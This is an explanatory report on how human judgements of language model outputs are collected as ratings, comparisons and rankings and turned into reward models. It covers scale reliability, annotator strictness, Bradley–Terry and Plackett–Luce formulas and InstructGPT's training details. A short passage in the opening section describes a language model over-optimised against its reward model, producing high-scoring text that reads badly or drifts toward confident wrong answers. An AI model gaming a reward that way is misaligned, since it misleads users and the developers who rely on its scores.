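# Rating scales and rankings for collecting human feedback on language model outputs, and what they leave out

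## How human judgements become a training signal

In work on language models, human feedback means people's judgements of the text a model produces. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. The text a user types in is the prompt, and an output to that prompt is a response. Developers pay people to read responses and record how good they are, usually as a score or an order of preference. This report calls these people annotators, though others call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Developers use the records to train models and to compare finished ones. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

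Without such training, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had completed only its first training on vast amounts of text, continued with the right name and then moved on to state governors, an executive order and facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

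### Why developers ask for judgements

To improve a model by trial and error, developers need a number that goes up when a response gets better. For some tasks a program can produce that number, by checking whether the answer to a sum is right, for example, or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. But most of what people ask a chatbot for has to be judged on qualities a program can't check in this way, such as whether the poem is any good.

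The example throughout is a user who asks how long cooked chicken keeps in the fridge and receives four responses.

| Response | Answer | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Three to four days (correct) | Terse |
| B | Ten days (wrong) | Friendly and detailed |
| C | None | A refusal |
| D | Three to four days (correct) | Long-winded |

A programmer could write a check for the phrase "three to four days". It would pass A and D and fail B and C, without ranking the answers in either pair, and it would be useless for the next question, about rice. Nobody has a formula for the right amount of detail, or for how much a pleasant tone should count. Yet a reader who knows the correct figure can pick the best of the four answers in seconds. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a description of such intuitions as "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate." Lambert adds that both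 people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

The argument holds only if the reader knows the correct figure. Someone who doesn't may well choose B. It also depends on readers agreeing with each other. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that one large group of researchers turned to human feedback because they had no clear metric to optimise. Many aimed for "high-quality" text without much discussion of whether people agree on what that is.

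### From prompt to trained model

Lambert traces the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using people's preferences between stretches of play. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for language models in 2022. Developers first train the model on well-written examples of questions and answers so that it learns to answer questions, and then they use the human judgements.

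The process starts with prompts. OpenAI took most of its prompts for InstructGPT from text that customers had typed into a test page, whereas Anthropic's early annotators made up their own in live conversations with the model. These details come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about six families of models.

The model then produces several responses to each prompt. It picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt yields different text on each run. OpenAI showed its annotators between four and nine responses at a time, and Anthropic showed two. Developers try to sample from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so that annotators judge the kind of text that model produces.

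For InstructGPT, an annotator rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice. The annotator then ranked all the responses. For the chicken question, the ranking might be A, D, C, B.

A group of annotators, such as OpenAI's team of about 40, cannot read every response generated during the rest of training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the annotators' judgements. It is usually a version of the same language model, altered to output a single number instead of text. Developers give it a prompt and two responses and adjust it until the response that the annotator preferred gets the higher number (a formula called the Bradley–Terry model supplies the exact target). For A and D, the training data contain the prompt, the two responses and the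 fact that the annotator preferred A, but not the annotator's opinion that D rambles. OpenAI had the answers to its extra questions, but Chalkidis found no mention of any special use for them in training the reward model.

After this training, the reward model can score any response, including ones that no person has seen. In the last step, the language model answers a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring text more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgements, and a language model trained too hard to raise its scores produces high-scoring text that reads badly. If many annotators had liked B's warmth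 and not checked the ten days, the reward model would tend to score warm, detailed text highly, and the language model would drift towards such text on every subject, whether or not it was right.

Developers often repeat this process several times. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. The early projects gathered about 50,000 to 200,000 compared pairs, by Chalkidis's count, and some later ones gathered millions. Many teams have also adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. DPO still starts from people's preferences, so almost all of the analysis in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* applies to it too.

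Comparing finished models requires human judgements but no reward model or further training. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena combines many such votes into a ranking of the models. Companies also collect comparisons inside their own products. Lambert was once asked to choose between two near-identical answers from test versions of ChatGPT, and notes that such choices may be used in the next round of training or only to compare models, depending on the company.

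### Ratings, comparisons, rankings and criteria

An annotator can give a judgement in three main forms. One is a single rating, which is an overall score for one response. Lambert gives an example scale from 1 to 5, on which 4 means correct, clear and useful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. On that scale, A would probably get a 4 and D perhaps a 3. B would get a 1 because it is incorrect, and C would get a 1 because it is unhelpful, even though B could make someone ill and C only sends the user elsewhere. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are a rating scale with just two points.

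In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. The choice is relative to the responses shown, so when both are wrong, an annotator without a tie option still has to prefer one, and it enters the data as the better response. Kirk and colleagues found that most projects offered no way to say that both responses were bad.

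A best-to-worst ranking puts three or more responses to the same prompt in order, as with A, D, C, B above. It gives more comparisons per sitting than a pairwise comparison, but it also records only which response is better than which. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that people find relative judgements natural to make, but that these carry less information than absolute scores, which are harder to collect. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings, if they collect any, as side information.

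None of the three forms defines "better". A criterion is a named quality that annotators judge, and the order of the chicken responses depends heavily on which one they apply. A and D tie on accuracy, B probably wins on friendliness, and C scores fairly well on harmlessness. Chalkidis found that developers used the same three broad criteria for nearly every model in the survey: helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Developers do not always weigh them the same way, even within one project. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the final models. An annotator who followed both instructions could rank C below B in the first task and above it in the second.

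### Human feedback in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics, code and other work that a program can check, developers increasingly reward the model for passing the check. Many of the judgements they still need come from other AI models. Lambert estimates that one item of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

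Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy. Annotators' scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many items, but an AI judge biased towards long answers will pick D over A every time. Some researchers therefore send the difficult items to people and the rest to a model. Lambert reports that companies still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage, but nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI judgements went into the latest models.

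AI companies mostly buy human judgements from intermediaries, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the data arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the sector at $17 billion or more, according to *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report on a physician who grades medical answers for Mercor. The physician and other specialists use a rubric, a list of specific requirements written by experts in the field.

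Hiring doctors makes sense because, as noted above, people can recognise a better answer only if they know enough about the subject, but it is expensive. According to Mercor's own figures, cited in Dagens PS's Swedish business report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, pay on Mercor averages $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Expertise also does not guarantee careful work. A communications specialist in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project for a leading AI company on which the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Such conditions give annotators good reason not to check facts, such as how long chicken keeps.

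The companies mostly keep secret how they turn this labour into training data. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only early versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama had good documentation of the process. By 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explained in its newest documents how it used human judgements in training, although Anthropic still mentioned workers who select preferred responses.

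The companies' 2026 disclosures add little to this. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, Anthropic states that outside workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and adds that chats users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may go into training. Neither document describes the annotators' instructions or the form or number of their judgements. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer, mentioning data that the company and its vendors create but not preferences. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries from A+ to F, gave both companies' summaries a D+ for usefulness in its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

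Lambert goes further and says that, as of 2026, no open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This looks right for the big companies in Chalkidis's survey. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons and extracts from its instructions, but Claude is closed. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT instructions, but neither the comparisons nor the model. Meta, Alibaba and Google (with its Gemma series) have released models but not the preference data behind them.

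The statement is probably too strong if taken literally, though. Jiang and colleagues list several open collections of human judgements. One of them, OASST, comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that in 2023 released its annotators' rankings, an account of how it had gathered them, and models trained on the data. The chipmaker NVIDIA comes close to this with its HelpSteer collections, which Lambert names as the largest recent releases of human preference data, although NVIDIA trained its own models on a mix of human and AI feedback. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that outsiders cannot see both the human judgements that shaped any leading open model and how its developers obtained them.

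## Rating one response at a time

An annotator rating one response at a time sees a prompt, the response and a scale. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to score each response from 1 to 7, considering its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their subjective judgement. Scales from 1 to 5 are also common, and some projects collect several scores per response. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 collection, annotators scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately on five-point scales. A developer can record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as 1 or 0.

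When several annotators rate the same response, developers usually average the scores. Response A (the terse, correct answer about the chicken) scores 6 if three annotators give it a 7, a 6 and a 5, and response B (friendly, detailed and wrong) scores 2 if they give it a 3, a 2 and a 1. Individual scores can differ considerably from these averages. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's ratings of 1,000 responses with the rounded average of three others, the typical gap was 1.08 points.

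### Training a reward model on ratings

Ratings give the reward model a target for each response separately. Bansal and colleagues first convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For a 1-to-7 scale, the simplest way is to subtract 1 and divide by 6, so A's 6 becomes 0.83 and B's 2 becomes 0.17. The reward model's raw output, *f*, can be any number, so a function called the sigmoid, σ(*f*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), squeezes it into the same range. The loss for one response is the squared difference between the prediction and the converted rating, *a*′:

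loss = (σ(*f*) − *a*′)²

Training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss over all the rated responses as small as possible. Statisticians call this kind of fitting regression. Suppose that the model starts out with a liking for B's friendly detail:

| Response | Rating | Target *a*′ | Raw output *f* | Prediction σ(*f*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
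| B | 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The average loss is about 0.21, and B contributes nearly three times as much to it as A. Training therefore lowers B's output and raises A's. The loss would be zero at raw outputs of 1.61 for A and −1.61 for B, but a real model rarely reaches those values because the same parameters have to fit thousands of other ratings.

The model learns to score A higher than B only because A's target is higher. The formula never compares the two responses, and responses with the same rating get the same target. The formula also treats ratings as cardinal data, so it penalizes predicting a 4 for a response rated 3 exactly as much as predicting a 7 for one rated 6.

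### Likert's method and the single question

People often call any short rating scale a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published a method for measuring attitudes in 1932. His respondents marked how far they agreed with each of many statements, not just one, and their score was the sum of their answers. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* gives a ten-statement scale for self-esteem at work as an example. On some such scales, a few statements are worded in the opposite direction, so the researcher reverses those answers (a 1 becomes a 5) before calculating the total.

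The sum is more reliable than any one answer because accidental errors partly cancel. A respondent may misread one statement and take another too literally, but is unlikely to err in the same direction ten times. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the average of ten answers has about a third the error of a single answer (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). An overall rating of a chatbot's response is only one answer, or one "item" in the terms of Likert's followers, so there are no other answers to cancel its errors.

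Averaging over annotators can also help make scores more reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items from six test sets on three scales. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when differences in scores come almost entirely from the items, and lower when they come from the annotators or from chance. The panel's ICC was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.94 from 0 to 10 and 0.95 from 0 to 100. For answers to open-ended questions, which are closest to a chatbot's everyday work, it was 0.90 on the 0 to 5 scale.

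Those figures are very good, but they describe the average of 12 people's ratings. For the open-ended answers, the standard formula for the reliability of averages implies an ICC of only about 0.43 for one member of that panel and about 0.69 for an average of three. Averaging also can't remove errors that all the annotators share.

### Unequal steps

Annotators using a scale from 1 to 7 don't have to treat the steps as equal. The step from 3 to 4 might separate an answer with a serious mistake from an acceptable one, while the step from 6 to 7 might reflect a neater sentence. Suppose one model's responses to two prompts score 3 and 7, and another's score 4 and 6. Both average 5, but the second model is better if the step from 3 to 4 matters much more than the step from 6 to 7.

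*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey of 38 papers that used such scales to evaluate generated text. Researchers treated the steps as equal in 31 of them, and only one paper gave a reason.

They also prove that averages can mislead even when the steps between scores are equal, because whole-number scores lose detail. In their model, an annotator has an exact opinion of each response and rounds it up to a whole number. Suppose one model's two responses are worth 2.9 and 3.9, and another's are both worth 3.1. The first model has the higher average, 3.4 to 3.1. After rounding, its responses score 3 and 4 while the second model's both score 4, so the second model has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but such small gaps are common when a developer compares a new model with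 a slightly older one.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend continuous scales, such as a slider from 0 to 100. This fixes the rounding, but annotators can still use the slider differently. In their example, one annotator scores everything between 0 and 10 and another scores everything between 90 and 100.

### Strict and lenient annotators

Suppose that strict annotators would give A a 3 and D (correct but long-winded) a 2, while lenient annotators would give A a 7 and D a 6. They all agree that A is one point better. But if a strict annotator rates only A and a lenient one rates only D, then D wins by 6 to 3. Collecting three ratings of each response doesn't necessarily help:

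| Response | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (strict), 3 (strict), 7 (lenient) | 4.33 |
| D | 2 (strict), 6 (lenient), 6 (lenient) | 4.67 |

A reward model trained on such ratings has no data on who gave each one, so it has to treat the difference between a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 7 as information about the response.

One remedy is to have the same person evaluate every system's output for a given input, as Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) strongly recommend in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations, and a formula converted those errors into scores. Even these professionals differed in strictness, apparently because some counted as major the errors that others counted as minor. For the chicken question, the same person would rate A, B, C and D, so a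 strict rater would lower all four scores.

Another remedy is to correct the scores afterwards, usually by converting them to z-scores. This means subtracting the annotator's average from each rating and dividing the result by the annotator's standard deviation (a measure of how widely their ratings spread). *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, does this with ratings from 1 to 5. If the strict annotators in the table average 2.5 over all their work and the lenient ones 6.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, every rating of A becomes +0.5 and every rating of D becomes −0.5, which puts A ahead of D again.

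Correcting each annotator's ratings with z-scores assumes that the annotators saw responses of similar quality. An annotator who received mostly bad responses will look strict, and the z-scores will make those responses look better than they are. The correction also doesn't fix unequal steps between points on the scale, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out. Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly, because it helped most in studies where their other advice wasn't followed.

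### Drift, crowding and ties

An annotator's standards can also change during the work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative English words and phrases were on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. The workers rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common when more time had passed.

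*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports somewhat more consistent annotators. They rated how similar pairs of model outputs were on three five-point scales. When they repeated 24 ratings on each scale, 16 to 19 matched exactly and none differed by more than one point. The sample is small, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality. Neither study shows whether annotators became steadily stricter or more lenient, or merely forgot their earlier answers.

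Ratings also produce more ties when most responses are decent. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above 4 out of 7. Two random responses would tie one time in seven if ratings were spread evenly over all seven points, but one time in three if they were spread evenly over only 5, 6 and 7. Ties probably become more common as models improve, since fewer of their responses deserve low scores.

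Annotators prefer one response to the other in many pairs with equal ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of response pairs that already had helpfulness ratings. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, the annotators consistently preferred one response. A reward model trained only on the ratings would get no signal from these pairs about which response was better.

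### How reliable ratings have proved

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, compared the two methods in three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. In one experiment of each pair, evaluators rated single texts. In the other, they saw two texts side by side and moved a slider towards the better one, further if it was much better. The table shows how closely the evaluators agreed, measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the order in which evaluators place the systems.

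| Texts | Criterion | Agreement, ratings | Agreement, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia extracts | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia extracts | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weather forecasts | Fluency | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Picture descriptions | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Picture descriptions | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Comparisons clearly increased agreement between evaluators on clarity but made little difference on fluency. Evaluators were also more consistent when they repeated a judgement, with their agreement with themselves rising from 0.53 to 0.69 on the clarity of the Wikipedia extracts.

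Belz and Kow found more statistically significant differences between systems with comparisons than with ratings in five of six cases, the exception being the fluency of the Wikipedia extracts. The results for forecasts and pictures are weaker evidence for comparisons, because those comparison experiments had 2.5 and 3.5 times as many trials as the rating experiments. But the Wikipedia experiments had 300 trials each, and comparisons still revealed 26 of 45 possible significant differences in clarity, against 19 for ratings.

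The picture experiment is also evidence that a continuous scale is not enough. Evaluators rated each description on a slider without visible numbers, and differences between evaluators accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between systems. Yet on fluency, they agreed about the order of the systems roughly as well as evaluators who made comparisons. They seem to have used different parts of the slider, each fairly consistently.

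What annotators rate may matter as much as the scale they use. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had three crowdworkers judge each of 300 outputs, 100 from each of three systems that turn structured facts into sentences. On a six-point scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.93 for informativeness when workers judged all the criteria in one task and 0.78 when they judged each criterion separately. For overall quality, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41, respectively. Workers could check informativeness against the facts on their screens, but their ratings of overall quality depended on taste and on how they weighed grammar, fluency and content. Giving a chatbot's response an overall rating is more like judging overall quality than judging informativeness.

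Novikova and colleagues' method, RankME, did better on quality. Workers saw the competing outputs together and scored each one relative to a reference text whose score was fixed, so an output that seemed twice as good got twice the score. In the separate task, the ICC for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.68 with RankME, and to 0.60 when workers used the same open-ended scoring without seeing the outputs together. More of the improvement therefore came from the open-ended scoring than from the side-by-side view. The plain six-point scale was already good enough for informativeness.

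Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared ratings with best–worst scaling, in which an annotator sees four items and picks only the best and the worst. These two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

Researchers collected about 64,000 judgements of 3,207 words and phrases with ratings and about as many with best–worst scaling. They split each set randomly in half and checked how closely the two halves agreed on the order of the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling needed only 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95. The gap was far wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

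This is strong evidence that ratings waste some of the annotators' effort, but the comparison isn't entirely even. One best–worst judgement involves reading four items and making two choices, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure how much harder that is than giving one rating. The extra reading hardly matters with short phrases, but it would with four long chatbot responses.

### The case for ratings

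Rating requires one judgement per response. Four responses need four ratings, but comparing every pair takes six comparisons. With nine responses, the numbers are nine and 36. Bansal and colleagues, who used an AI model to annotate their training data, paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because they showed the AI each pair in both orders. With human annotators, rating saves less work than these counts suggest, because evaluators make relative judgements much faster than absolute ones, according to Belz and Kow, and developers don't have to compare every pair.

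Ratings are also absolute. If a model produces only B (wrong) and C (a refusal), an annotator can give both a 1, and the developer learns that the model has no good answer to the chicken question. A forced comparison wouldn't show this. Wang and colleagues addressed the problem by adding the option "Neither response is valid" to their comparisons, but that option doesn't distinguish two mediocre responses from two excellent ones.

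The advantage depends on annotators meaning the same thing by the same number. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging across annotators is justified only if they agree on what the best and worst possible outputs look like. For translation, developers can establish that agreement by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect version, but there is no single best poem to show them. Written descriptions of each point, like those on Lambert's scale, probably help, though they can't settle every case.

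Despite these weaknesses, ratings can train a good reward model. Wang and colleagues trained models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the comparisons scored 91.5. Their best model, which was trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons, scored 94.1.

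## Ranking responses from best to worst

Annotators who give the same response very different ratings can still agree on which of two responses is better. For example, the strict and lenient annotators in the previous section would all choose response A (correct but terse) over response D (correct but long-winded). Leniency raises an annotator's ratings of both responses equally, so it doesn't change which one they prefer, and annotators don't have to agree on what a 5 means.

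A best-to-worst ranking of K responses settles all K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once, or 36 pairs for nine responses.

Pairwise comparisons and rankings both record less information than a good measurement would. According to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982), comparisons are only about 64% (2/π) as efficient as measurements when a sound scale exists and the errors follow a bell curve. Bradley recommends comparisons for qualities that have no natural scale, such as taste and smell, and the quality of a chatbot's response has no natural scale either.

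### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn choices between two items into numbers. He observed that people who judge the same pair repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He explained this by proposing that the quality someone perceives in, say, a sample of handwriting varies around a typical value, and that the person chooses whichever sample seems better at the time. When two samples are similar in quality, each will often be chosen, but a beautiful sample will almost always beat a scrawl. The share of judgements that favour one sample therefore shows how far apart the two are in quality.

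In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, perceptions of each sample follow a normal distribution, independently of the other samples and with the same standard deviation. If 76% of judgements favour one sample over another, the two are one of those standard deviations apart on the scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The assumption of equal variation matters because, when perceptions vary more, it takes a larger difference to produce the same share of preferences. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example in which 71% of judgements favour specimen B over A and 71% favour C over B, although one of these differences is one and a half times the other. Opinions of a poem probably vary more than opinions of a storage time, so a 71% preference may reflect a larger difference in quality between two poems than between two answers about storing chicken.

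Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. They gave each item a positive number, its worth, and assumed that people choose item 1 over item 2 with this probability:

P(1 over 2) = worth₁ / (worth₁ + worth₂)

An item with a worth of 3 beats one with a worth of 1 three times out of four. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the formula in the 1920s while working on chess tournaments. The Elo ratings of chess players are closely related to it.

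Reward models use the same formula, but with a score *r* that is the natural logarithm of an item's worth. The probability then becomes σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the sigmoid function from the previous section. Thurstone's version uses a bell curve instead of the sigmoid, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results.

The model can also predict comparisons nobody has made. Bradley describes a taste test of four versions of a product, in which people made 372 comparisons, none of them between versions 3 and 4. The estimated worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model predicts that people would choose version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time (0.23 / 0.37). It can predict this because people had compared both with versions 1 and 2. The model also fitted the comparisons people did make. For example, version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 trials,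 and the model's estimate was 116.

### From pairs to whole rankings

The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett extended this idea to longer lists. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

Suppose that an annotator ranks the chicken responses D, A, B, C. This person likes background information, believes B's wrong figure of ten days and has no use for C's refusal. Suppose also that a reward model gives D a score of 2, A 1.5, B −0.5 and C −1. The corresponding worths (*e* to the power of each score) are 7.39, 4.48, 0.61 and 0.37. The model's probability for the annotator's exact ranking is:

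| Choice | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| D from all four | 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48 + 0.61 + 0.37) | 0.58 |
| A from A, B and C | 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61 + 0.37) | 0.82 |
| B from B and C | 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.37) | 0.62 |
| Whole ranking | Product of the three | 0.29 |

If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible rankings would have a probability of about 0.04. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

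Plackett–Luce assumes that the odds of one response ranking above another don't depend on what else is on the list. This is doubtful when some responses are near copies. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and D, and a developer adds A2, which differs from A by one word. The model gives all three the same worth, so it predicts that D will come first a third of the time. But the half who prefer D to A will presumably also prefer it to A2, so D should still come first about half the time.

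A developer can train a reward model on whole rankings or split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, points out that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods approach the correct scores as the data grow, but that training on whole rankings makes better use of a large dataset. The proof assumes that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. Real annotators and reward models probably meet neither condition exactly, so the size of the advantage in practice is uncertain.

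### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT on rankings

OpenAI asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this was a faster way to collect pairs. An annotator who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs after reading nine texts, whereas comparing each pair separately would mean reading 72. OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

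At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, as if each were an independent judgement. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't help it judge new ones. This happened because pairs from the same ranking overlap. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could adjust to the same text eight times.

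OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model scored each response once, and the training program used those scores to calculate the loss for every pair. It then updated the reward model once per batch of 64 prompts, which contained up to 2,304 pairs. The change improved the reward model's accuracy on new data and saved computation, since nine responses needed nine passes through the reward model rather than 36.

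For one prompt, the loss is:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other))

The sum is over all pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by the number of pairs prevents a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

With the scores above, the probability that an annotator prefers D to A is σ(2 − 1.5) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. For A over B, it is σ(1.5 + 0.5) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The annotator's ranking gives six pairs:

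| Preferred | Other | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| D | B | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| D | C | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A | B | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| A | C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B | C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The average loss is 0.21. Training pushes the two scores in a pair apart, and the size of the push is 1 minus the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. The push is 0.38 for D and A and 0.05 for D and C. A reward model that still rewarded B's friendly detail, and scored B at 1 and A at 0, would give A a 27% chance of beating B. The loss for that pair would be 1.31 and the push 0.73. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores close together.

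Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings from four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators in their training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted an annotator's choice nearly as well as another annotator would have.

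### What the scores mean

The data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If the reward model added 10 to all four scores in the example, every probability and every loss would stay the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant never changes what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The constant can differ between prompts, because annotators never compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about chicken and a poem. The taste test could rank versions 3 and 4 because other comparisons connected them, but nothing connects responses to different prompts except the reward model's tendency to give similar texts similar scores.

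A top-ranked response may therefore still be bad. Suppose four answers about storing rice all recommend dangerously long times, and an annotator ranks them from least to most dangerous. The reward model could fit that ranking with the same scores of 2, 1.5, −0.5 and −1, and the least dangerous answer would score as high as D. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from comparisons in which every response is wrong, since the preferred one may be less wrong.

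The missing zero point does little harm when a developer only wants the language model to move towards better responses to each prompt, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which response is best. It matters much more if the developer uses the score to decide whether a response is good enough to show a user. OpenAI shifted all the scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged 0. This gave zero a rough meaning across all prompts together, but not for any particular prompt.

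The size of a difference in scores reflects how consistently people would choose one response over the other, not how much better they think it is (preference strength). If a developer made a copy of D with one spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the original, so the difference in scores could be large even though the mistake hardly matters.

A single ranking can't determine how far apart the scores should be. Doubling the four scores in the example lowers the average loss from 0.21 to 0.11, and larger multiples lower it further, so the best-fitting scores would be infinitely far apart. Hamilton and colleagues explain that finite estimates require some upsets, so that however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In reward model training, the upsets come from annotators who disagree about similar responses, and the scores stay finite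 partly because developers stop training early.

### Ties and near-equal responses

OpenAI encouraged its annotators to declare a tie when two responses seemed similar in quality, but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. If the annotator had tied D and A, the ranking would have produced five training pairs instead of six, with no direct evidence that D and A should receive similar scores.

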